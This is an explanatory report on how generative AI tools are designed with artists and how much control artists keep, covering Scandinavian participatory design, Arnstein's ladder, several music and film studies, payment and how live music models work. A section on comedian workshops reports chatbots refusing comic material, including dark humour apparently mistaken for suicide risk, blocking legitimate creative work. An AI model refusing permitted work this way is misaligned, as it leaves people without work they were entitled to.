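# Designing generative AI tools with artists, and how far this keeps creative control in human hands

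## What does it mean to design a generative tool with artists and keep them in control?

Generative AI tools produce new text, images, sound or video after training on many existing examples. Musicians, filmmakers, writers and visual artists often help build them, usually because a company or university group has promised a tool that suits their work and leaves the creative decisions to them. Google still presents its tools this way in *5 new Google Flow Tools designed by visual artists* (Sethumadhavan, 2026), which introduced additions to Flow, the company's program for making images and video.

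The singer and producer Jacob Collier spent a year working with Google on MusicFX DJ, which generates a continuous stream of music while the player types and adjusts descriptions of it. Collier and the engineers looked for controls that would offer more than text does. As a result, the version Google released in October 2024 lets players take out the drums or the bass, make the sound brighter or darker, and set the key and tempo, according to Google DeepMind's *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024). Musicians could ask for features, but Google decided what to release. It kept a second set of tools, Music AI Sandbox, for invited musicians to test, and said that "successful elements" of it would go into public products.

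How much control this gave anyone depends on what counts as control. Players decide what their sessions sound like, and Collier influenced which controls every player gets. Neither DeepMind's post nor Google's *How Jacob Collier helped shape the new MusicFX DJ* mentions Collier or the players having any role in choosing the recordings the model learned from. Scandinavian workers and computer scientists faced much the same problem about fifty years ago, while developing the methods that many of today's artist collaborations resemble.

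### Origins in Scandinavian workplaces

Participatory design means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them a share in the decisions. Co-design is the practical work of doing this, such as workshops, shared prototypes and joint revision. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces the practice, which was named later, to four metal factories in Norway and Sweden in 1970.

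That year the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union decided to start its own research on the computer systems employers were bringing into factories. Pelle Ehn, a computer scientist who worked on several of the projects that followed, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the study began conventionally, with researchers investigating and local unions commenting. Union members found that they could not apply the results to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems and the researchers assisted them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week, for two or three hours at a time, and did homework in between. Their best-known achievement was a series of "data agreements", first a local one in 1974 and then a national one in 1975. These required management to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems early, and in language that non-specialists could follow.

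DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, showed that workers could have representatives in design meetings and still have little influence on the design. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, management was introducing a planning system that split each repair into tiny prescribed steps, down to crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Every project group had at least one union representative, but Ehn calls the union's chance of influencing the design through these groups "more or less illusory". Discussion stayed technical, and how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda. The union then set up its own 14-member investigation, with the DEMOS researchers working for it, and demanded a halt until the two sides agreed on the system's design and use. Management accepted, and the repair workers drew up an alternative in which teams would plan their own work.

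From 1977 Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, but if the talks failed, the employer still decided. Ehn concluded that taking part in design is not enough to make a workplace democratic, and that workers also need knowledge built up independently of management and an organisation that can use it in bargaining.

### The UTOPIA project

By 1980 the researchers had noticed another limit. A union could bargain over how an employer introduced a machine, but the machine's design had already ruled out many of the things the union wanted. The research programme for UTOPIA, quoted at length in Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2005), therefore proposed an "offensive" strategy in which unions would develop their own technology. The project started in 1981 with about fifteen people, including graphic workers and researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus, and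 was backed by unions representing some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers. It focused on newspaper page make-up, the arranging of text and pictures on a page, which was then moving from the workbench to the computer.

The designers first tried interviews and diagrams of information flows, but made no progress with the graphic workers until they used mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and menus drawn on paper. With these props, the workers could lay out a page as if the equipment existed and find out what they needed from it. Ehn's explanation is that skilled people know more than they can put into a specification. They can tell when work has gone right or wrong, often without being able to state a rule.

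The graphic workers gained a good deal. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which listed what workers should demand of new equipment, and unions used them in local negotiations. The state-owned publisher and computer supplier Liber developed a system with the project, and the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet installed a pilot version. Bødker and colleagues rate the tool itself below the experience and the methods. They report that union members came to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did. Lundin also cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. Sweden's strong unions might explain that difference even without UTOPIA.

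They did not win the new way of working for which they had designed the tool. Kraft and Bansler (1992) report in *The Collective Resource Approach* that, under an agreement with Liber, the UTOPIA team was to help install the system at Aftonbladet and define how people would divide the work around it. Management refused to co-operate and the journalists' union opposed the experiment, so the newspaper bought the technology and the team had to abandon the rest of the plan. The system did little better as a product. Before it was ready for the market, the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing.

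Ehn attributes the failures to the limited resources of small countries and sees no fault in the model of design. Kraft and Bansler think the researchers underestimated employers' power and overestimated the unions' interest. Lack of money explains the sale of the rights, but not why Aftonbladet, which paid for the tool, rejected the conditions the tool's designers wanted to attach.

Researchers kept using the methods after the political aims had faded. Kraft and Bansler observed in 1992 that researchers in this tradition had already moved away from questions of power and towards making the design process more co-operative and more fun. Eight years later, Bødker and colleagues conceded, "We have become more of designers than of politicians." A workshop with prototypes can therefore use methods that come directly from UTOPIA and still lack the union, the independent investigation and the agreement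 that gave the original participants some leverage. However, screenwriters' and actors' unions have since bargained over AI in their contracts.

### Degrees of participation

Almost any contact with users can pass for participation, so it helps to have a scale. The most cited one comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) examines federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes and ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power citizens had over the result.

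| Rung | What happens | Invented example with a music tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on powerless boards to win their support | A company lists musicians as advisers to promote a finished tool |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the participants and leave the problem alone | A company holds sessions to calm musicians' fears about AI |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A company announces which controls it will remove |
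| 4. Consultation | People give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | A company surveys its testers |
| 5. Placation | People advise and the powerholders decide | Musicians propose controls and the company picks among them |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and make trade-offs | A release needs the agreement of both musicians and company |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats | Musicians have a majority on the board that approves releases |
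| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | A musicians' co-operative owns and runs the tool |

Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism, with real power beginning at partnership. On this scale, Collier's work with Google looks closest to placation, since he advised and helped develop the controls while the company kept the power to decide. The label is harsh for a famous musician who can walk away, as the tenants in Arnstein's examples could not, but it is accurate about who made the decision.

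Arnstein also explains why asking people what they want can mislead even when the asker is sincere. Poor mothers repeatedly said in surveys that they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else was possible and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. Arnstein argues that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that a free prepaid health plan was an option. Musicians are in a similar position if a company asks them which slider they would like and nobody has told them that they could also ask about the training data.

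Arnstein admits that her ladder is crude. In reality there might be 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also notes that hiring can occur on any rung, because an institution may employ people for their skills or to keep them quiet. So knowing that a company pays its artists is not enough to tell how much they decide.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, sort participation in AI by its purpose. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this is partly the industry's view of itself. Some projects use participants to improve a model's performance, for instance by having them label data. These participants have fixed roles and may never learn what the whole system is for. Other projects use participants to improve the design process, through user studies, co-design or human-in-the-loop development, in which people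 repeatedly direct or correct a system's output. These participants have some influence over the goals, but the designers often set the agenda, and participants don't get to discuss whether the product should exist at all. Most collaborations between artists and AI companies probably belong in this second group.

The remaining purpose, collective exploration, is rare in AI. A community organises the project around its own needs and may drop it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. They then refused to let companies have the recordings and insisted that any technology built from them must benefit Māori directly. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages, was just as self-governing in its methods and put meeting agendas to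 a vote. However, Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use Masakhane's datasets to improve commercial products without helping the people who made the datasets.

They use cases like these to draw up questions for anyone who runs such a project: whether participants can question whether the product should exist, what participants own, and whether they can withdraw without harm to themselves. A project without good answers risks participation-washing, where people's involvement makes it look legitimate without giving them influence.

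### How a generative model learns and takes direction

The requests an artist can usefully make also depend on the underlying model. Training a generative model sets its parameters, which are a very large number of adjustable values. In a typical music model, software first turns recordings into a sequence of short coded units of sound. The model predicts each unit from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct unit more probable next time. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a piece of music on its own. It assigns a probability to every possible next unit, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and starts again. MusicFX DJ does this one clip at a time, using the music it has just generated and the player's text.

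Willison (2025), in *Magenta RealTime*, reported that the first version of this Google model had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 190,000 hours of stock music, nearly 22 years of continuous playback. At release, Google had given no details of what the recordings were.

A prompt is the text, sound or image an artist gives the model to describe the result they want. The software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar descriptions, and the model uses this list at every prediction. Shaping the output with an input in this way is called conditioning. Because embeddings are numbers, an artist can blend them. If e₁ is the embedding for "jazz piano" and e₂ is the one for "heavy drums", and their sliders are set to w₁ and w₂, the simplest blend is the weighted average (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂) / (w₁ + w₂). Raising the second slider therefore moves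 the next clip towards the drums. A model can also take more specific inputs. Magenta's *Lyria RealTime API*, a description by Google's music research team of the model that now powers MusicFX DJ, lists tempo, key, brightness and note density. An artist who changes any of these inputs in response to the output is steering the model.

The same list includes settings for what the team calls "chaos". These change how the model draws from its probabilities and don't describe any musical quality. One setting is the temperature, T. The chance of drawing a possible next unit is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the model's score for that unit. A high temperature evens out the odds, so unlikely continuations turn up more often. A second setting, top-k, restricts the draw to the k most likely candidates. Because the draw is random, one prompt can give many different results, and much of an artist's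 work with these tools consists of choosing among them.

Unlike any of the above, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. It means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as one artist's recordings, until its output more closely resembles them. To do this, the artist needs either the parameters or the owner's permission to adjust them through a service. Some developers release models with open weights, so others can download the parameters, run the model and adapt it. Magenta did so in June 2026 with Magenta RealTime 2, a model of 2.4 billion parameters that runs on a MacBook and responds to text, audio and MIDI, the standard format in which instruments exchange notes.

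An artist can therefore change a prompt in seconds, but adding a new kind of control is harder. A brightness slider works only if engineers have trained the model to respond to brightness or have built something around the model that adjusts it. Anyone who wants a control that does not exist yet has to persuade those engineers to build it or gain access to the model.

### Output, tool and terms

Claims that artists are "in control" of a generative tool can refer to three things. One is a say over the output, which means deciding what a particular song, film or picture becomes. Suno Studio, from the music-generation company Suno, offers a lot of this control. According to Suno (2025), subscribers can generate new versions of a single part, such as the vocals or drums, set tempo and pitch, and export the result to a digital audio workstation (DAW), the software in which musicians record, arrange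 and mix.

A say over the tool means influence on which controls exist and how they behave. Collier had some, and so did UTOPIA's graphic workers.

Having a say over the terms means helping to decide whose work goes into the training data, who gets paid, and when and to whom the owner releases the tool. Many musicians object that they have had no such say. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, said that the AI music business rests on musicians' intellectual property "without transparency, consent, or payment" (WBUR, 2026). Merritt speaks as a campaigner, and the campaign asks AI companies for licensing deals and partnerships. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are participating, so a musician whose recordings end up in a dataset without their knowledge has supplied material but has not participated.

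Users of Whisk, an image generator from Google, could direct what it generated and keep what they liked, but they had no say over the tool or its terms. Google's *Whisk is moving to Flow on April 30, 2026* (2026) gave them about seven weeks' notice that the tool would close. Google chose which of Whisk's capabilities would move to Flow, and would permanently delete any images still in a user's library after April 30. This notice gave people time to save their work, and counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder.

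Helping to design a tool does not bring influence over the terms on which it is sold. The graphic workers helped to specify a page make-up system in detail but could not stop its supplier from selling the rights.

### The loop of design and the loop of use

The phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous because a generative tool involves two loops. In the design loop, artists try a prototype and tell the engineers what is missing, the engineers change it, and the artists try again. This takes weeks or months and produces a tool. In the use loop, an artist enters a prompt, listens to or looks at the result, changes something and generates again. This can take seconds and produces a piece of work. Someone may repeat the use loop hundreds of times a day without ever having taken part in the tool's design.

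Ehn explains how design and use connect through the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a "language-game", a shared activity whose rules people learn by joining in. Ehn treats designing software as one such game and using it as another, and the moves people make in design change the rules of use. For example, Lyria RealTime lets a player silence the drums, the bass or "other" instruments. Because the designers chose those groups, someone who wants to remove only a violin has no switch for it and must try to get the effect with words.

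Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues contrasted designing systems to fit people with enabling people to design their own. Google's Infinite Crate partly does the second. Musicians had told Google's researchers that they were interested in a music model but needed it inside the software they already used. Engineers built a plugin that brings Lyria RealTime into a DAW, and Google released it. Six months later, in March 2026, Magenta published the plugin's code under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so a musician who can program or has an AI coding tool can build a different interface without asking Google.

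That freedom applies to the plugin but not to the model. Magenta's original announcement, *Live Generative Music in your DAW*, explains that Lyria RealTime cannot run on consumer hardware, so the plugin needs an internet connection and an access key from Google. If Google withdrew the service, every modified version would stop producing music until someone rebuilt it around a model that runs locally. The team has said it hopes to add a local option.

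## How do researchers build tools together with artists?

Researchers usually recruit a small group of artists, interview them or hold workshops, build a prototype, let the artists use it in their own work, and then revise it. Artists can influence what kind of tool it will be if they join before there is a prototype, but those who join later can mostly influence its controls.

Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025), in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, argue that most music AI projects involve musicians only after the tool exists. In the earlier work they reviewed, developers often inferred what musicians needed from common ways of composing, or gave musicians a finished tool and discussed it afterwards. They did not count projects, so "most" is the impression of researchers who know the field. They mention exceptions, such as a study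 in which six musicians gave regular feedback while researchers improved a set of tools. In their own project, they asked musicians what to build before building it.

### Recruitment and interviews

Researchers have often chosen the medium, the budget and the model before any artist joins the project. In *Composers' Evaluations of an AI Music Tool*, Row and Fazekas (2024) started with a model from their earlier research, which generates jazz piano variations from a melody and chords. They had four professional composers listen to its output and answer fifteen questions. One composer would not call the variations successful without a way to trace how the model got from the original to the result. The researchers therefore changed how the model samples its notes, so that an interface could show the steps in between. They also began asking whether an output was useful rather than whether it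 was good.

Other requests came too late or were outside the tool's scope. One composer generally preferred models that work with audio, because their results were weirder, but this model worked with MIDI. The composers also wanted training data from people who had consented. Row and Fazekas list this as a consideration but report no change to the data.

Researchers can also interview artists before building anything for them to try. For *Designing with Cinematic Language*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced filmmakers and four design students how they already used video generators. Most could say what a scene should convey but struggled to get the model to produce footage that conveyed it. One director could spend a whole afternoon generating variations of a single scene. Participants wanted to set and preview the camera work directly, and wanted the software to learn their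 habits only if they could see and reject what it had learned. The researchers turned these answers into three design goals for a new system, CineAssist. At this stage, the filmmakers could influence which problems the system would address, but the researchers decided how it would address them.

Artists' requests also depend on which questions researchers ask them. *Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023) surveyed 23 creative professionals in late 2022 to find out how they might take part in developing AI. Only three clearly said they worried about AI replacing their work, and thirteen were more or less excited about AI. Some feared large amounts of poor work, or thought instant results would weaken the creative process by skipping the exploration that leads to good accidents. Only one directly mentioned copyright. Inie and colleagues suggest the others may not have felt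 threatened by copyright issues, or may have expected a technical solution. A simpler explanation is that none of the survey's six questions was about training data, consent or payment, while one was about replacement. Most respondents also worked in software-related fields such as games and interface design, which the researchers say may have made them more welcoming towards AI.

### From workshops to a prototype

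Krol and colleagues planned to build an AI tool for composing but had not decided in advance what it would do. Five formally trained musicians came to their first workshop, which lasted three hours. Each had composed a piece beforehand and taken notes on the process, so the discussion could start from real decisions. They then wrote short pieces from prompt cards describing situations such as a tarantula falling into your lap. They worked either with another musician or with Music Transformer, an existing model that generated new harmonies for what they played on a keyboard.

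The researchers had designed this exercise to find out what an AI would need to act as a collaborator, but the musicians did not want an AI collaborator. They valued working with other people and felt that a machine had no experiences or emotions to bring to the music. One called writing the melody and chords "our possession". However, they were open to a tool that would offer variations on an idea they already had. One compared this to the PowerPoint feature that suggests new designs for a slide but keeps its structure. The researchers then decided to build a variation tool, which is the clearest example in the project of musicians changing its direction.

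Six different musicians came to the second workshop. They uploaded music to a simple website, where Music Transformer generated new harmonies for it, and then discussed what a proper variation tool should do. The type of tool was already settled, and the musicians were choosing its features. They wanted to control how much the music changed and in what way. One wanted to train the model on their own ideas, and several wanted the tool inside their digital audio workstation (DAW).

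Music Transformer offered too little control for this, so the researchers replaced it with a system based on MusicBERT, a model that describes each note by eight values: its bar, position in the bar, instrument, pitch, duration, loudness, tempo and time signature. The system hides, or "masks", some of these values, and the model predicts new ones from the surrounding music. For example, if a musician masks the pitches of 10 notes in a 40-note phrase, only those 10 pitches can change. Masking 30 pitches allows a much bigger change.

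| What musicians asked for | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Control over how much changes | Users set how many notes the system masks |
| Control over what kind of change | Users choose which of the eight values to mask |
| More control over the process in general | Users can choose which bars to vary and leave the rest as context |
| A model trained on their own music | Nothing in this version |
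| A tool inside the DAW | Left for later, as a possible plugin |

The researchers made two further changes after finding faults themselves. Short phrases tended to produce overly simple variations, so they added a function that inserts new notes. Masking notes at random could make the result sound disjointed, so they added an option to mask one value, such as pitch, across a whole bar. One musician later picked out the note-adding function as the point where the results became interesting. Good features in co-design can therefore come from researchers as well as from artists' requests.

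### Using the prototype in real work

Six musicians, three of whom had been to one of the workshops, then used the system in their own homes and studios for two weeks. They spent a combined 35 hours with it, or just under three hours per person per week. They could work on their own projects, but the researchers asked them to keep each input to about 15 bars so as not to overload the server. They kept journals and took part in a group discussion at the end. (Krol and colleagues give the total for the whole study as 13 musicians, although their participant lists add up to 14.)

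The musicians mostly used the tool to find ideas. They generated variations of variations, kept the few bars they liked and deleted the rest. One said that little of the finished piece came from the system, but that they had got an idea from it to work from. Another first tried to fit the tool into an established way of composing, then decided that its main benefit was breaking old habits.

Two weeks of use also revealed problems the workshops had missed. A classical pianist found "position" confusing because it is not a musical term, while an electronic producer who knew MIDI understood it immediately. Changing the time signature seemed to do nothing, and participants suggested a control for musical accents instead. The position and time signature controls came from the way MusicBERT encodes notes, so the researchers' choice of model determined most of what the musicians could adjust.

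The musicians again asked for DAW integration, which Krol and colleagues considered outside the scope of the project. Their paper reports no revised version of the tool after the trial.

### Changing the tool during a session

At Sony Computer Science Laboratories (CSL) in Paris, researchers changed a prototype while the artists were working with it. *Melatonin* (Deruty and Grachten, 2022) describes a four-day session in 2021 with Hyper Music, a French-led duo whose company produces music for advertisements, television and films.

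 The tool was BassNet, a model that takes a recording without a bass part and generates a bass line to fit it.

BassNet predicts the pitch of each note, f, and the strengths of its harmonics, which are the tones at f, 2f, 3f and so on that together give the note its character. A simple synthesiser then adds up one wave for each harmonic:

a₁ sin(2πft) + a₂ sin(2π·2ft) + a₃ sin(2π·3ft) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths and t is time. The producers found the result synthetic and inexpressive. They asked for a richer sound and referred to the controls on analogue synthesisers. During the session, the researchers added two controls. One weakens the even-numbered harmonics relative to the odd ones, and the other, "harmonic variation", exaggerates changes in the strengths during a note. The researchers also let notes slide into one another.

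All of these changes affected the synthesiser and left the neural network as it was. Deruty and Grachten call harmonic variation a "rather ad-hoc fix" and doubt that it offers developers much technical guidance, but it mattered a good deal to the music. When the even harmonics and the lowest two are weak, the strongest remaining tones are at 3f, 5f, 7f and so on, and listeners can hear two pitches in a single note. The producers built much of the song around this sound, and the researchers went on to study why people hear it.

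*Insights on Harmonic Tones from a Generative Music Experiment* (Deruty and Grachten, 2026) describes an equal partnership between two producers and two researchers, with no financial interest and with each side free to intervene in the other's work. CSL and Hyper Music had collaborated since 2018, and three of the four people had known one another since 1995.

The earlier paper makes the partnership look a little less equal. Artists who work with CSL agree to deliver one or more songs made with its tools. For this project, the producers were to centre the songs on the AI's output while keeping to pop conventions such as a steady tempo. Sony's researchers wrote both papers, and in the later one they thanked the producers but did not list them as authors. Neither paper mentions Hyper Music having a say over BassNet's training data, ownership or release. The producers did influence the tool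 quickly and directly, helped by years of trust that a new recruit to a university study would not have.

### Building tools for one film

For the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the story came before the tools, which reversed the usual order. Its director, Connie He, developed the story as a side project over about a year and a half and went through some 27 versions, according to *Connie He Creates a New Animation Language with AI* (Beach, 2026). The film follows a woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake, and it shows her hallucinations in a rough, painted style that is very hard to animate by hand.

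Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes what its researchers built for the film. Text prompts produced random and often bizarre movement, so the researchers built a way for animators to make a rough version of a shot in their usual software and have a model repaint it. They also built tools for fine-tuning Google's image and video models on the production designer's artwork, and for changing one region of a shot without regenerating the rest. In one shot, a researcher marked where the heroine's hair needed more volume and had the model add a tuft there.

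The team reviewed shots every day. Connie He told No Film School in *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* that sometimes an artist could solve a problem by painting over a frame, and at other times the team had to develop a new tool. She also said the goal was never to save time. The animators, unlike the musicians in Krol and colleagues' trial, could therefore keep changing the tools until late in production.

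Sundance Collab's *Connie He* lists the director as an animation director and creative technologist at Google DeepMind, so she was working with colleagues at a company that owned the models, and few artists could expect the same treatment. Google's account is partly publicity, but it names the animators and researchers behind particular shots and shows what each contributed, which makes the claim of joint work fairly easy to believe.

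### When the problem is the filter

Artists sometimes object to something that no workshop can change. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind ran three-hour workshops in 2023 with twenty professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience as a group. They gave the models an average of 54.6 out of 100 on the Creativity Support Index, which covers enjoyment, expressiveness and whether the results were worth the effort. A score of 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent.

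The comedians complained mainly about what the models wrote or refused to write, and much less about the interface. Many found the jokes bland. One participant could not get a comic monologue about Asian women, while another reported that a similar request about a white man worked. A third asked for dark humour and the model stopped producing material, apparently because it treated the request as a sign of suicide risk. Comedians often write something offensive, see that it doesn't work and cut it, but the filters blocked such material before they could judge it. One participant wanted performers to control the filter settings.

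The companies had set those filters through training and moderation, and the comedians were using finished products. Mirowski and colleagues accept that there are safety reasons for public chatbots to avoid offensive material, since a model usually lacks information about the speaker and the audience. They suggest that communities of artists could adapt models to their own norms, decide how to moderate the output and control the training data, but admit that handing over responsibility for preventing harm carries risks. The researchers left these proposals for others to take up, so the comedians helped diagnose the problem but did not get a different tool. They were also judging models from 2023, and newer ones may refuse different things.

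### Who takes part, and who sets the question

All of these groups were small, and most consisted of people already willing to talk about AI. Krol and colleagues recruited through a music faculty and their own contacts, and their group included no musicians over 45. Row and Fazekas's four composers were all between 25 and 34. Mirowski and colleagues deliberately chose comedians who already used AI. Artists who reject generative tools are unlikely to attend a workshop about improving one, so these studies cannot show how many artists want such tools.

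Researchers can reasonably defend using small, selected groups of artists. A small study can find a need without measuring how common it is, and one confused pianist is enough to show that a label is unclear. Differences within a group can be useful too, as when a drummer preferred to vary rhythm and others preferred to vary pitch. Mirowski and colleagues expected their choice of participants to make the ratings more favourable, which makes the mediocre score more convincing as criticism. They also had an ethical reason for recruiting people who were already open about using AI. One participant had lost friends over an AI show, and this choice reduced the risk of the same happening to others.

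The objection that researchers choose the question is harder to answer. Krol and colleagues let musicians decide what kind of AI tool to build, but the project was always going to build one. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about bias, censorship, missing context and blandness before they started, and asked about all of these in the discussions. The comedians' examples are specific enough to show that these problems were real, but they don't show that the comedians would have raised these problems first. Some participants asked whether the researchers were on the AI's side or the comedians'. The researchers answered that they wanted to build useful tools and wanted the industry to listen to criticism. Two of the researchers had performed comedy with AI since 2016.

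A long partnership can give an artist some influence over the research question. In *Artificial Intelligence in Music and Performance* (2020), the scientist Baptiste Caramiaux and the performer Marco Donnarumma look back on five years of working together. For the dance and music piece *Corpus Nil*, they wrote software that turns sounds and voltages from the performer's muscles into music. Caramiaux had been studying how movements vary in space, but Donnarumma's slow, twisting choreography, which hid the hands and head, shifted the research towards how muscles work together. Because they wrote the paper together, both gave their own account. The drawback is that this took years and involved one artist, whereas researchers can hear from several in an afternoon workshop.

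### Pay

Payment varies widely and is often low. The hourly figures below are simple divisions of the amounts that the researchers report.

| Study | What participants did | Payment | Approximate hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirowski and colleagues | Three-hour workshop | £300 | £100 |
| Krol and colleagues, first workshop | Three hours, plus composing a piece beforehand | $80 gift card | Under $27 |
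| Krol and colleagues, second workshop | Three hours | $20 gift card | $6.70 |
| Krol and colleagues, two-week trial | About six hours of use each, plus a journal and discussion | $30 gift card | Under $5.20 |
| He and colleagues | Interview of about an hour | $7 | $7 |
| Inie and colleagues | Written survey | Draw for five $25 gift cards | About $5.40 per person on average, if all 23 entered |

Krol and colleagues explain that unexpected funding problems forced them to cut the payments, which made recruitment harder. They say many musicians were still interested because they wanted to influence how AI music tools develop. Seven dollars may also buy more in Shanghai, where He and colleagues work, than in London. Inie and colleagues openly call their prize draw "symbolic compensation".

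These explanations are fair, but low pay is still a problem because it favours people who can afford to give their time away, or who are keen enough on AI to do so, which makes a self-selected group even less typical. Artists' expertise also sometimes determines what the researchers build. The musicians who suggested a variation tool gave the project its main idea, and an $80 gift card is a modest fee for that. The study here that paid artists most came from a company with a commercial interest in language models, so better pay may also make artists more dependent on the companies they are criticising.

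The Sony session had no set fee, and Deruty and Grachten present the lack of financial interest as freedom from commercial pressure. But the session probably cost the producers more than the researchers, since the producers were taking four days away from a business that sells music while the researchers were presumably doing their jobs.

### What happens to the prototypes

Most of these projects did not end with a tool the participants could keep using. Several musicians in Krol and colleagues' trial wanted to make the system part of their work, but the researchers hosted it for only two weeks. The researchers hoped a plugin would eventually let participants carry on. BassNet was a research prototype that ran on CSL's server. In its account of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, Google mentions a product release for only one of the tools, a feature that raises finished video to 4K resolution. That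 feature is useful to filmmakers, but it has little to do with the control over movement and style that the team built the other tools to provide.

A prototype can be worthwhile even if nobody sells it. Hyper Music finished a song, and Connie He's team finished a film. Other developers can learn from what the musicians said about controls and labels. UTOPIA's participants similarly valued the experience more than the system. Researchers who do not have to serve a mass market can also build for a few people, or for one. However, abandoning a tool mostly hurts the artists. Researchers can still publish a paper about it, but a musician who has learned to compose with it has to find another way to work.

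Bespoke instruments may offer one way around this. In *From the Speculative to the Tangible*, Aynsley, Barker and colleagues worked with Disabled musicians on instruments designed for individual players, which are usually slow and expensive to develop. The musicians' ideas began as pictures from an image generator, and the group turned them into rough craft models and then into 3D-printed prototypes. The generative model is a sketching aid here, and the player does not need it to play the finished instrument, so a company could change or withdraw the image generator without affecting instruments already printed.

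## How does a musician steer a model while it is playing?

With most music generators, the musician writes a prompt, waits for a finished clip, and has to prompt again to correct it. A live music model produces a continuous stream of sound, which the musician changes by moving sliders, playing notes or typing new descriptions while the music plays. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the term and two examples, Lyria RealTime and Magenta RealTime. Lyria RealTime is the model behind MusicFX DJ. Magenta RealTime shares its basic design but has open weights, and Magenta RealTime 2 followed in June 2026.

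The Lyria Team sets three conditions for a live music model:

- **Generation at least as fast as playback.** If a model takes L seconds to produce T seconds of audio, its real-time factor is T/L, which must be 1 or more. The large version of Magenta RealTime reaches 1.8 on an H100, a data-centre chip, so two seconds of music take it about 1.1 seconds.
- **Causal streaming.** Each new stretch of music depends only on the music and the player's inputs up to that point.
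- **Responsive controls.** The latency, or delay between the player's action and its effect on the sound, must be short.

A model that generates music quickly may still respond too slowly for a musician to steer it. For example, a program that writes a three-minute song in one minute has a real-time factor of 3, but a player who dislikes the chorus can do nothing about it until the next song. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, also treat throughput and response delay as separate limits. They add that developers measure latency on different hardware and without a shared procedure, so figures from different systems are only roughly comparable.

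### From tokens to sound

Stereo audio at the quality these models produce consists of 96,000 numbers a second, which is too many to predict one by one. Magenta RealTime therefore predicts short coded units called tokens, and a program called a codec converts sound to tokens and back. The codec divides each second into 25 frames and describes each frame with up to 64 tokens. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. Magenta RealTime generates only the first 16 tokens of each frame, which saves time but loses some fidelity.

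The model must therefore produce 25 × 16 = 400 tokens a second. It works in two-second chunks, so each chunk holds 800 tokens. (Magenta's comparison of its two models gives 400 for a chunk, but that is the number for one second.) Every chunk goes through the same cycle:

1. The software collects the last ten seconds of output in a coarse form, with four tokens per frame, and adds 12 tokens that represent the player's prompts. This makes 1,012 tokens.
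2. One part of the model, the encoder, processes all of these together.
3. Another part, the decoder, predicts the new chunk frame by frame and, within each frame, token by token.
4. The codec turns the new tokens into sound. The new chunk joins the ten-second history and the oldest one drops out.

The last ten seconds of music are enough for the model to continue a riff or a chord progression, but it cannot refer back to anything older, so it does not produce verses and choruses by itself. A player who wants the opening theme to return after a minute has to bring it back, and a prompt is a crude way to ask for a particular melody.

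### Mixing prompts

The weighted average that blends two prompts works for any number of them:

c = Σ wᵢ M(cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here M(cᵢ) is the embedding of prompt cᵢ, wᵢ is its slider setting and c is the blend that the model receives. With "techno" at 3 and "flute" at 1, this gives

c = (3 × M(techno) + 1 × M(flute)) / (3 + 1) = 0.75 M(techno) + 0.25 M(flute)

Embeddings in this system have 768 numbers. If they had only two, with techno at (0.8, 0.2) and flute at (0, 1), setting the sliders to 3 and 1 would give a blend of (0.6, 0.4). Setting them to 6 and 2 would give the same blend, because only the ratio counts. A player therefore cannot make the music follow the prompts more closely by turning up all the sliders in proportion.

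Musicians can also use recordings as prompts, which helps when a sound is hard to describe. The Lyria Team expects recordings to work better than text, since the model learned from embeddings of audio. Text embeddings differ enough from audio embeddings that a very small network could tell them apart more than 90% of the time, and using text embeddings directly lowered the sound quality. Lyria RealTime therefore uses another network to move each text embedding towards those of high-quality recordings. This probably makes most text prompts sound better, but it also builds in a preference for clean recordings.

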